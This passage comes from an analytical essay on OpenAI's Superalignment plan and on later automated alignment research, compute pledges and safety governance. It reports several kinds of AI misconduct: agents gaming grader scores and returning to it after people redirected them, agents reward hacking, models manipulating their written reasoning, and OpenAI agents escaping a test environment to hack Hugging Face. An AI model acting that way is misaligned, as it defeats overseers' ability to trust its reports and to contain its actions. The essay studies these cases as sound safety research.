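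The small size of the models also limits the result. Approaches based on reinforcement learning or on examples in the prompt mostly failed because the models weren't capable enough, but they might work best with larger models. The student had only eight times as many parameters as its supervisor. The real gap was wider because the student came from a newer generation, but the 2023 plan had to allow for a gap of up to 10,000 times in effective compute.

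Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' methods than they would have needed to come up with them. This favours the plan and matches Leike's long-standing prediction that research is easier to evaluate than to produce, although the researchers already knew from the scores which methods were worth understanding. Wen and colleagues expect that agents optimized only for results will eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify, and suggest training agents to make their work easy for people to understand.

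### Ten alignment failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents a more practical job in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026). The agents trained small open models, of about 2 to 7 billion parameters, to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour that public benchmarks measure.

For each failure, four agents surveyed the literature. Five Claude Opus 4.8 agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Before each attempt, an agent wrote a short paper describing its method, which it couldn't revise after seeing the results. A monitoring model read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or learned from a more capable model's answers. Training with each approved method lasted about 30 minutes on one processor, and a separate program then scored the model.

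The score resembles PGR but is stricter, because 100% means a perfect benchmark result rather than the result the model reaches when trained on correct answers. Chen and colleagues measured the share of the gap to a perfect result that a method closed on each of three to five benchmarks, then took the geometric mean. A method that closes 90%, 40% and 10% of the gap has an ordinary average of 47% but a geometric mean of 33%, and a method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero overall. They also excluded any method that significantly lowered the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

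The first version of the report, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gives these results for the best methods:

| Failure | Behaviour the agents tried to reduce | Distance to a perfect score covered |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Stating something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
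| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Acquiring resources covertly or harmfully without need | 41% |
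| Hallucination | Making claims that a given source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's false belief | 26% |

These improvements mostly held up outside the benchmarks the agents were optimizing. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They reduced bad behaviour in nearly all comparisons under Petri, a tool in which an AI system tries to provoke misbehaviour over several turns of conversation. When agents optimized a single benchmark, the gain didn't generalize, which supports the April report's advice to use several datasets during the search.

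The monitoring flagged 2.4% of the 1,601 attempts as cheating, and none of these became a reported result.

#### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers $150 an hour to propose methods. Each had at least a year of technical experience in AI safety and a published paper on one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The team implemented the ideas and scored them the same way.

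The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. Model use cost about $4 an hour per agent, excluding the cost of processors.

This comparison favors the agents, because the researchers had to submit a method without trying it, while each team of agents tried about 150 and kept the best. It was also hard for an untested idea to score well. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero. A researcher who had seen that result could have fixed the problem and tried again. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't direct and that researchers at the leading AI companies might have done better.

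Anthropic reports that, on deception, agents covered 85% of the distance on average and human proposals covered 20%. The 85% is an average of the best method from each of several runs, while the 20% is an average of every human idea. The agents' best method was only about 20% better than the best human idea.

Next, the team gave agents a human idea to start from in thirty runs, which did about as well as thirty runs in which agents chose their own direction. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either, which seems to contradict the April finding about varied starting points. The results may differ because the problems do. Known methods did poorly on weak-to-strong training, so searching widely helped. The literature already had good treatments for the ten failures, and every agent read about them at the start. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used the same published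 technique.

Chen and colleagues conclude that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. That is true only in a narrow sense, because people had already decided which failures to study, how to measure them, and which methods to forbid.

#### A weaker model helps to align a stronger one

The last experiment is closer to bootstrapping. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some but not most of its alignment training. Opus 4.8 is slightly more capable than Sonnet 5, scoring 158 to 156 on a general index of ability. Sonnet 5 could only create training data, not change the training method.

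In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions. The best solution covered 65% of the distance to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. That solution used about 2,400 training examples, which Anthropic says makes it roughly 15,000 times more efficient than the company's normal procedure.

The efficiency figure is hard to interpret because the normal procedure also has to produce good behaviour that these ten measures don't cover. The 65% has a weakness too, because the agent optimized its Petri score directly, whereas in the main experiments the researchers kept Petri back as an independent test. They also didn't test whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks. The two systems were only two points apart on the index, which makes this a very mild case of a weaker system aligning a stronger one.

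### Research without an answer key

Both Anthropic studies work because an agent can try something, get a numerical result within hours and try again. The April report concludes that the bottleneck in alignment research is shifting from having and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. Anthropic wrote that the result is "certainly not a sign" that its models are now general-purpose alignment scientists. The August report's new title also narrows its claim, from "reliably mitigate alignment failures" to "mitigate well-characterized alignment failures".

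Chen and colleagues chose their problem partly because of an argument from the UK's AI Security Institute that automating other kinds of alignment research could be dangerous. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) borrow Leike's distinction between crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, and fuzzy ones. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. Bowkis and colleagues worry about those where human judgment is systematically wrong, such as deciding what an experiment on a small, harmless model implies about a large and dangerous one. *Can we safely automate alignment research* draws a similar line between empirical and conceptual research.

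Bowkis and colleagues think AI agents doing research could lead a company to deploy a misaligned system even without scheming, because somebody has to combine many separate findings into one judgment about whether the system is safe, and the findings may share a flaw.

A hypothetical calculation shows how a shared error across tests can mislead a reviewer. Suppose there is an even chance that a new system is scheming, and agents test it in ten ways. A harmless system passes every test, while a scheming one has a 50% chance of passing each. If the tests are independent and the system passes them all, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that all ten tests rest on the same false assumption, which would let a scheming system pass every one. After ten passes, the chance that it is scheming is then still about 17%. Although each result is accurate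 on its own, a reviewer who treats the tests as independent will be far too confident that the system is harmless.

Human researchers make this mistake too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect it to be worse with AI, because copies of one model share the same training and can produce more studies than anyone can compare. In most sciences later work corrects such errors, but in alignment research the first sign of an error might be the behaviour of a system already in use.

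This critique also bears on Anthropic's hope of extending weak-to-strong methods from crisp tasks to fuzzy ones. Bowkis and colleagues point out that people can't directly measure whether an ability has generalized to a task if they can't evaluate performance on that task. They suggest either understanding generalization well enough to predict it or improving human judgment through scalable oversight. But existing oversight methods such as debate break a question into parts and don't have a good way to combine uncertain, related answers. The April results give some reason to take the objection seriously, since one method worked on chat preferences and mathematics but failed on code, and the researchers knew this only because they had the answers.

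A month before the first Anthropic study, Africa (2026) argued in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that carrying out experiments was no longer the main bottleneck. The hard part, in his view, was turning a vague concern into a precise question and deciding which questions matter. He expected AI to help with suggestions but not to replace human judgment within 18 months. Neither study tests this prediction, because in both, people had chosen the question and made it precise before the agents started.

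Arcadia Impact, whose alignment team runs similar experiments, has tried agents on a wider range of tasks. *automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three runs, each with four to six Claude agents. In the most open-ended run, which went worst, the agents had to gather evidence for a claim about Claude's influence on AI safety researchers and write it up as a blog post, which language models then graded. After about 150 submissions the post had barely changed, because the agents were trying to raise their scores instead of collecting evidence. People told them to try something else, but they went back to trying to raise their scores.

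In the best run, the agents had to give a model a backdoor that would survive later finetuning. They reached the maximum score almost immediately, which made the score useless. They then designed harder tests of their own and found a method that worked. Agents can evidently do more than raise a given score, at least when success is as easy to recognize as whether a backdoor survives.

The three runs are only case studies, and the instruction to argue for a fixed conclusion may have encouraged bad behaviour in the open-ended run. But repeating the second and third runs gave similar results. In the first run, a researcher who knew the task well reported that everything had gone smoothly, missing that some agents had spent part of their time gaming the score. The agents' descriptions of their own work also became harder to understand as the runs went on. These findings are less reassuring about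 human review than Anthropic's April report.

Chen and colleagues also worry that alignment research could fall behind work on capabilities, where feedback is easier to obtain. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour, but some failures may appear only when a system works on its own for days, so research on those failures would get feedback much more slowly. They propose training models to predict which experiments are worth running. New or very rare failures are even harder to study because no benchmark for them exists.

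Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing agents on fuzzy research whose outcome people already know. Researchers could take a finished project that is too recent to be in a model's training data, give the model the early notes, and see whether it reaches the right conclusions. They could also let non-experts supervise the agents and have experts check the result, much as Bowman and colleagues did with people using a chatbot. This setup resembles the 2023 experiments, with people in place of the weak model and research judgments in place of yes-or-no labels.

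## What the episode shows about the agenda's institutional footing

OpenAI closed the Superalignment team in May 2024 but kept the idea of automating research. By September 2026, it was aiming to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 that could work on alignment, among other subjects. The 2023 plan also included a dedicated alignment team and a promised share of compute, and what replaced them is much less clear.

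### OpenAI's safety teams after May 2024

That May, OpenAI announced a safety and security committee to advise on safety decisions across all its projects. In August it appointed Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who works on AI security, to its board, as Goldman reports. Some alignment research belonged to the safety systems group. Johannes Heidecke took over that group in 2024 and worked on model alignment, rule-based rewards and tests for dangerous capabilities, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*.

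Two other teams did different work from Superalignment, though their names make them sound like its successors. AGI Readiness, under Miles Brundage, advised OpenAI on how ready the world was for more capable AI. OpenAI disbanded it in October 2024. Quartz reports that its economists moved to work under the company's new chief economist and that the other members would go to various teams. Brundage left, saying that neither OpenAI nor any other leading AI company was ready for AGI. An OpenAI spokesperson told CNBC that the company fully supported his decision to do policy research outside the industry.

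Altman announced the Mission Alignment team in September 2024, with Joshua Achiam in charge. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that in early 2026 the company moved the team's seven employees elsewhere and made Achiam "chief futurist". The "alignment" in the name is misleading, because the team's job, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Ftrain, was to communicate OpenAI's mission to the public and its own staff. Its closure is therefore weak evidence about technical research.

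The reorganisation of July 2026 matters more. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. Heidecke was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. Stan counts this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI put its safety organisation under a research leader. The arrangement could bring safety researchers closer to the training runs they need to influence. But when safety and other research compete for processors, the person speaking for safety may also be responsible for the other research.

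OpenAI has kept publishing safety work. Its *Safety* page for October and November 2026 lists a post on detecting misalignment in its most capable models, an update to the document that describes how its models should behave, and a tool called Control Room for tracking and stopping AI workloads. The Superalignment team had started from the expectation that models would become harder to supervise as they became more capable, and in the same two months OpenAI published research that found this, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

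Much of this recent work focuses on detecting when a system misbehaves. The Superalignment team also wanted to do this for validation, but it intended weak-to-strong generalization for the earlier step of training.

### From alignment researcher to AI researcher

Altman announced the new goals in an October 2025 livestream. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (2025), OpenAI wanted an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. AI Productivity's *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern* (2026), which relies on MIT Technology Review, reports that OpenAI refocused its entire research operation on this effort and planned to run the intern on hundreds of thousands of processors.

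OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had met the first goal. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026), the 2028 system would also set its own research questions and need less supervision.

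| | Goal of July 2023 | Goal of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| System | Automated alignment researcher | Automated AI researcher |
| Subject | Aligning its successors | Deep learning and alignment |
| Date | Mostly finished by mid-2026 | March 2028 |
| Compute for alignment | 20% of what OpenAI had secured | No share stated |
| Who builds it | A dedicated team | The research organisation |

The new date is about 20 months later than Leike's schedule, a modest delay for a project this ambitious. The change in scope is more important. Leike's team was responsible only for the part specific to alignment, while OpenAI's goal now also covers ordinary machine learning research.

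OpenAI writes that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher", and that more capable, aligned systems could help secure critical infrastructure and defend against dangerous AI agents. But it admits that it doesn't yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors with little human help, and it doesn't assume that alignment will keep pace.

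The system could plausibly do what the first claim describes, because most daily alignment work is ordinary machine learning. That doesn't establish how much alignment research it would actually do. The 2023 plan put alignment first, but OpenAI's 2026 statement does not.

OpenAI's data suggest that when nobody has reserved freed-up compute, most of it goes to other models. On 7 August 2026, the company restricted where its GPT-6 Astra model could run because of signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the number of processors allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the loss. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of this compute and that the total fell by only about 2%.

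OpenAI concludes that compute under new controls will naturally move to other research uses. Stopping a dangerous project therefore gives alignment researchers more processors only if someone decides to reassign the processors to them.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay alongside the September post. Kahn reports that Pachocki saw the need for defensive systems as the best reason to keep training much smarter models rapidly. Pachocki also wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Kahn finds the argument circular because Pachocki's answer to the danger of powerful AI is more powerful AI. The two positions could be consistent if OpenAI put defensive and alignment work first and slowed everything else, but OpenAI would again have to set an order of priority.

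Pachocki also described a problem for the validation step of the old plan. Companies check reasoning models partly by reading the reasoning the models write out as they work. He said this was becoming less reliable because advanced models can manipulate that reasoning and sometimes complete complex tasks without writing any.

The intern is also a long way from replacing alignment researchers' judgment. Very little of what OpenAI's agents write is high-level planning, and more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. This fits Leike's prediction that engineering would come first, but it doesn't settle whether AI can do the part his team was supposed to automate.

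### Did the promise give way to commercial demand?

On one account of the episode, OpenAI made a voluntary promise that nobody had defined or could enforce, and did not keep it once the company needed its processors for products. Leike's resignation posts support the second half of this account, as does Kokotajlo's statement that people focused on AGI safety were "being increasingly marginalized". The New Yorker investigation goes further and, in Tech Brew's summary, found that OpenAI abandoned its safety-first mission as it grew and closed most of its safety teams. When the magazine asked to speak with researchers working on existential safety, a company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing."

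Later critics describe a similar culture. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in autumn 2026 after more than three years there. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* reports that he accuses OpenAI of fixing problems only after they emerge and of having far less redundancy than nuclear engineering or aviation. His testimony is useful because he doesn't share all of the Superalignment team's concerns. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that Robinson isn't especially worried about existential risk.

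California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July cyberattack in which its AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A spokesperson for OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singles out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had worked extensively and openly to address it.

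These allegations concern 2026, so they can't show why executives refused the Superalignment team's requests in 2023 and 2024. Products may not fully explain the refusals, because the processors the team was denied could have gone to training the next model instead of serving customers. Nobody has published an account of where they went. The distinction matters for any remedy, because a company with plenty of revenue and no new products could still prefer capability research to alignment.

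It is easier to establish that the pledge itself was weak. The team had no clear way to calculate its 20%, so it couldn't show that a particular refusal broke the pledge, and no outsider had the right to check.

OpenAI also had trouble keeping a more recent promise. On 12 September 2026, Altman pledged to match Anthropic's offer to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the access of an employee. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of employee-level access. He notes that OpenAI linked them to a different commitment, the White House accord of September 2026, without mentioning Altman's pledge, though he allows that they may be a first step towards fulfilling it. Altman's pledge was specific enough for an outsider to notice within two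 weeks that the agreements differed from it, which nobody could do with the compute pledge.

Mowshowitz doubts that better definitions are enough. He thinks a company determined to get around a rule will always find a way, so rules work only where the culture supports their purpose. He may be right about determined evasion, but a clear number could have helped the Superalignment team in an ordinary budget dispute, even with well-meaning executives.

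### Did the work simply continue elsewhere?

OpenAI's own account is that it folded the team's work into its wider research, and even Kokotajlo said that some of the work continued.

The company's actions in 2026 give this account some support. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and it says it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead. The figure happens to match the 2023 pledge, but this compute goes to watching models at work rather than to research into how to train models that people can't judge.

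The agreements with outside evaluators cover alignment too. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training. Leike's plan called for this kind of validation, and he had thought that a team inside OpenAI was badly placed to audit the company.

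Safety work clearly continued, and it may now use far more compute than the Superalignment team ever received. It is harder to show that this particular research programme continued. OpenAI writes that its alignment work "starts with measuring and mitigating the safety problems we see today" in coding agents, which is reasonable when agents are breaking out of their test environments. But OpenAI had set up the Superalignment team in addition to such work.

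Evidence of continuity would include a team responsible for supervising superhuman AI, a stated budget, or a series of papers on the subject. Baker and Gao's later publications are some evidence of this kind. The representative's answer to the New Yorker is evidence against continuity, but it is weak evidence because one confused press officer may not know what a large research organisation is doing.

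### How portable was the agenda?

Later research suggests, more hopefully, that the team mattered less than it seemed because its people and methods could move elsewhere. Leike was in effect relying on this when he joined Anthropic to continue the same mission. Chen and colleagues, whose group includes Leike's former OpenAI colleague Kirchner, cite the July 2023 announcement when they explain why companies may let AI agents do alignment research. OpenAI had also released its weak-to-strong code, which made it easier for outsiders to repeat the experiments on open models.

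Sutskever took the broader goal to a new company, Safe Superintelligence, in June 2024. It raised $1 billion within four months, and Nvidia later invested $5 billion, bringing its reported funding to $8 billion, according to Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (2026). The funding shows that investors will back a company that promises safe superintelligence, but not that the company is working on weak-to-strong generalization.

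How portable the agenda is depends on which part of it someone wants to move.

| Task | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Measuring PGR where the answers are known | Small open models and a few processors |
| Letting agents search for better methods | The same, plus paid access to a leading commercial model |
| Testing a method on a leading model | The model's parameters, the developer's training systems and suitable data |
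| Running an automated alignment researcher at scale | A model good enough to do the work and a very large amount of compute |

A university could afford either task. Anthropic's experiment on the second cost $18,000, but its agents were copies of a Claude model that only a leading developer could have built. Outsiders can rent such a model only while its developer sells access.

Testing a method on a leading model usually requires the developer's cooperation. A university could have found Anthropic's impressive result on small models, but not the disappointing one on Claude Sonnet 4.

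OpenAI's spending gives a rough idea of the cost at scale. In August 2026, its median researcher used more than $600 of AI agents a day at customer prices, and researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. A team of 25, about the size of Superalignment at its end, would spend about $3.75 million over 250 working days at the median rate and about $44 million at the higher one. OpenAI's 2023 grant programme was worth $10 million. The estimates for the team exclude the cost of training the models the agents experiment on, and the 2023 plan involved many more agents than 25 people could direct.

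The agenda therefore moved easily from one leading developer to another, and its small experiments could be run almost anywhere. But those experiments were meant to prepare for aligning a frontier model and giving it most of the alignment research, which still requires a company like OpenAI or Anthropic. Researchers who leave such a company over its priorities have to join another that faces many of the same commercial pressures.

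### Is the footing firmer now?

Anthropic's commitments are voluntary too, and it has already weakened an important one. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards it will have in place as its models become more capable. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the February 2026 revision dropped a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change shows that competition can alter a written safety policy at the company where much of this work now takes place, although the pledge did not concern compute for research.

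Anthropic has been more open about compute than OpenAI was in 2023. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies disclose how they divide their compute, and gave Anthropic's own figures. Safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's AI research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* reports that 6% to 12% of Anthropic's computing resources went to safety monitoring. That range probably combines two estimates, because EconoTimes gives 12% as the share for research and development led by AI.

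Anthropic's 6% covers all safety work and is a share of a total that excludes the compute used to serve customers, so it isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 20% or with the 1% to 2% that the Superalignment team reportedly received. If research and development used half of Anthropic's compute, safety would have had about 3% of the whole. The figure is also for only one week, and Anthropic didn't promise to maintain it. Still, Anthropic stated the denominator and the date, and it plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures. If the evaluators can publish what they find, the public will at least know when the share falls.

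The White House accord commits OpenAI to independent assessments of its safety controls, but it relies on companies to police themselves. California's lawsuit could have more force. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the suit uses a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices and argues, among other things, that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. If a court accepts this argument, companies may have to take more care that their public statements about safety are true. But the suit's central claims concern testing and monitoring, and a court would find it hard to hold a company to a compute pledge with several reasonable meanings.

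Laws reserving compute for safety research still appear to be only proposals. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites an AI Futures Project plan for minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research that outsiders can inspect. ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, asks companies or governments to require a 25% share once models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability. GPT-6 Astra scores 169, so the rule wouldn't apply yet. The trigger is clear, but the 25% figure is based on the share of nuclear plants' capital costs that goes to safety, which is weak evidence of how much compute alignment research needs.

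Pachocki wants today's voluntary safety frameworks to become mandatory, with outside auditors, and OpenAI says the law should require companies to report their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Neither proposal would reserve compute for alignment.

Any such rule would also need a way to measure how companies use their compute. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every workload, including its processor hours and details such as who ran it and on which model. Each company would then classify the workloads and publish the totals. Dean and Larsen think this basic version would be too easy to cheat, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If that means six percentage points of all compute, the method would be accurate enough to enforce their example of a 20% cap on capability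 research, but much less useful for checking a safety share as small as Anthropic's.

A company might not lose much by promising a fixed share of its compute in advance. In Gan's economic model, a company divides its compute between capability research, safety research and customers while a regulator tries to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Under the model's main assumptions, moving compute from customers to safety research, and moving more of it early on, cuts a 75% chance of catastrophe to 51% and a 25% chance to 14%. The numbers depend on assumptions that nobody can check yet. But the benefit of moving compute early is a reason not to leave most of a pledge until its final year, as one reading of OpenAI's promise would have allowed.

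Gan also finds that committing to a constant share before anyone knows how well safety research will work loses little, unless the safety research also advances capabilities. Automating alignment research likely falls under that exception, because a system that can do alignment research can probably do most other machine learning research as well.
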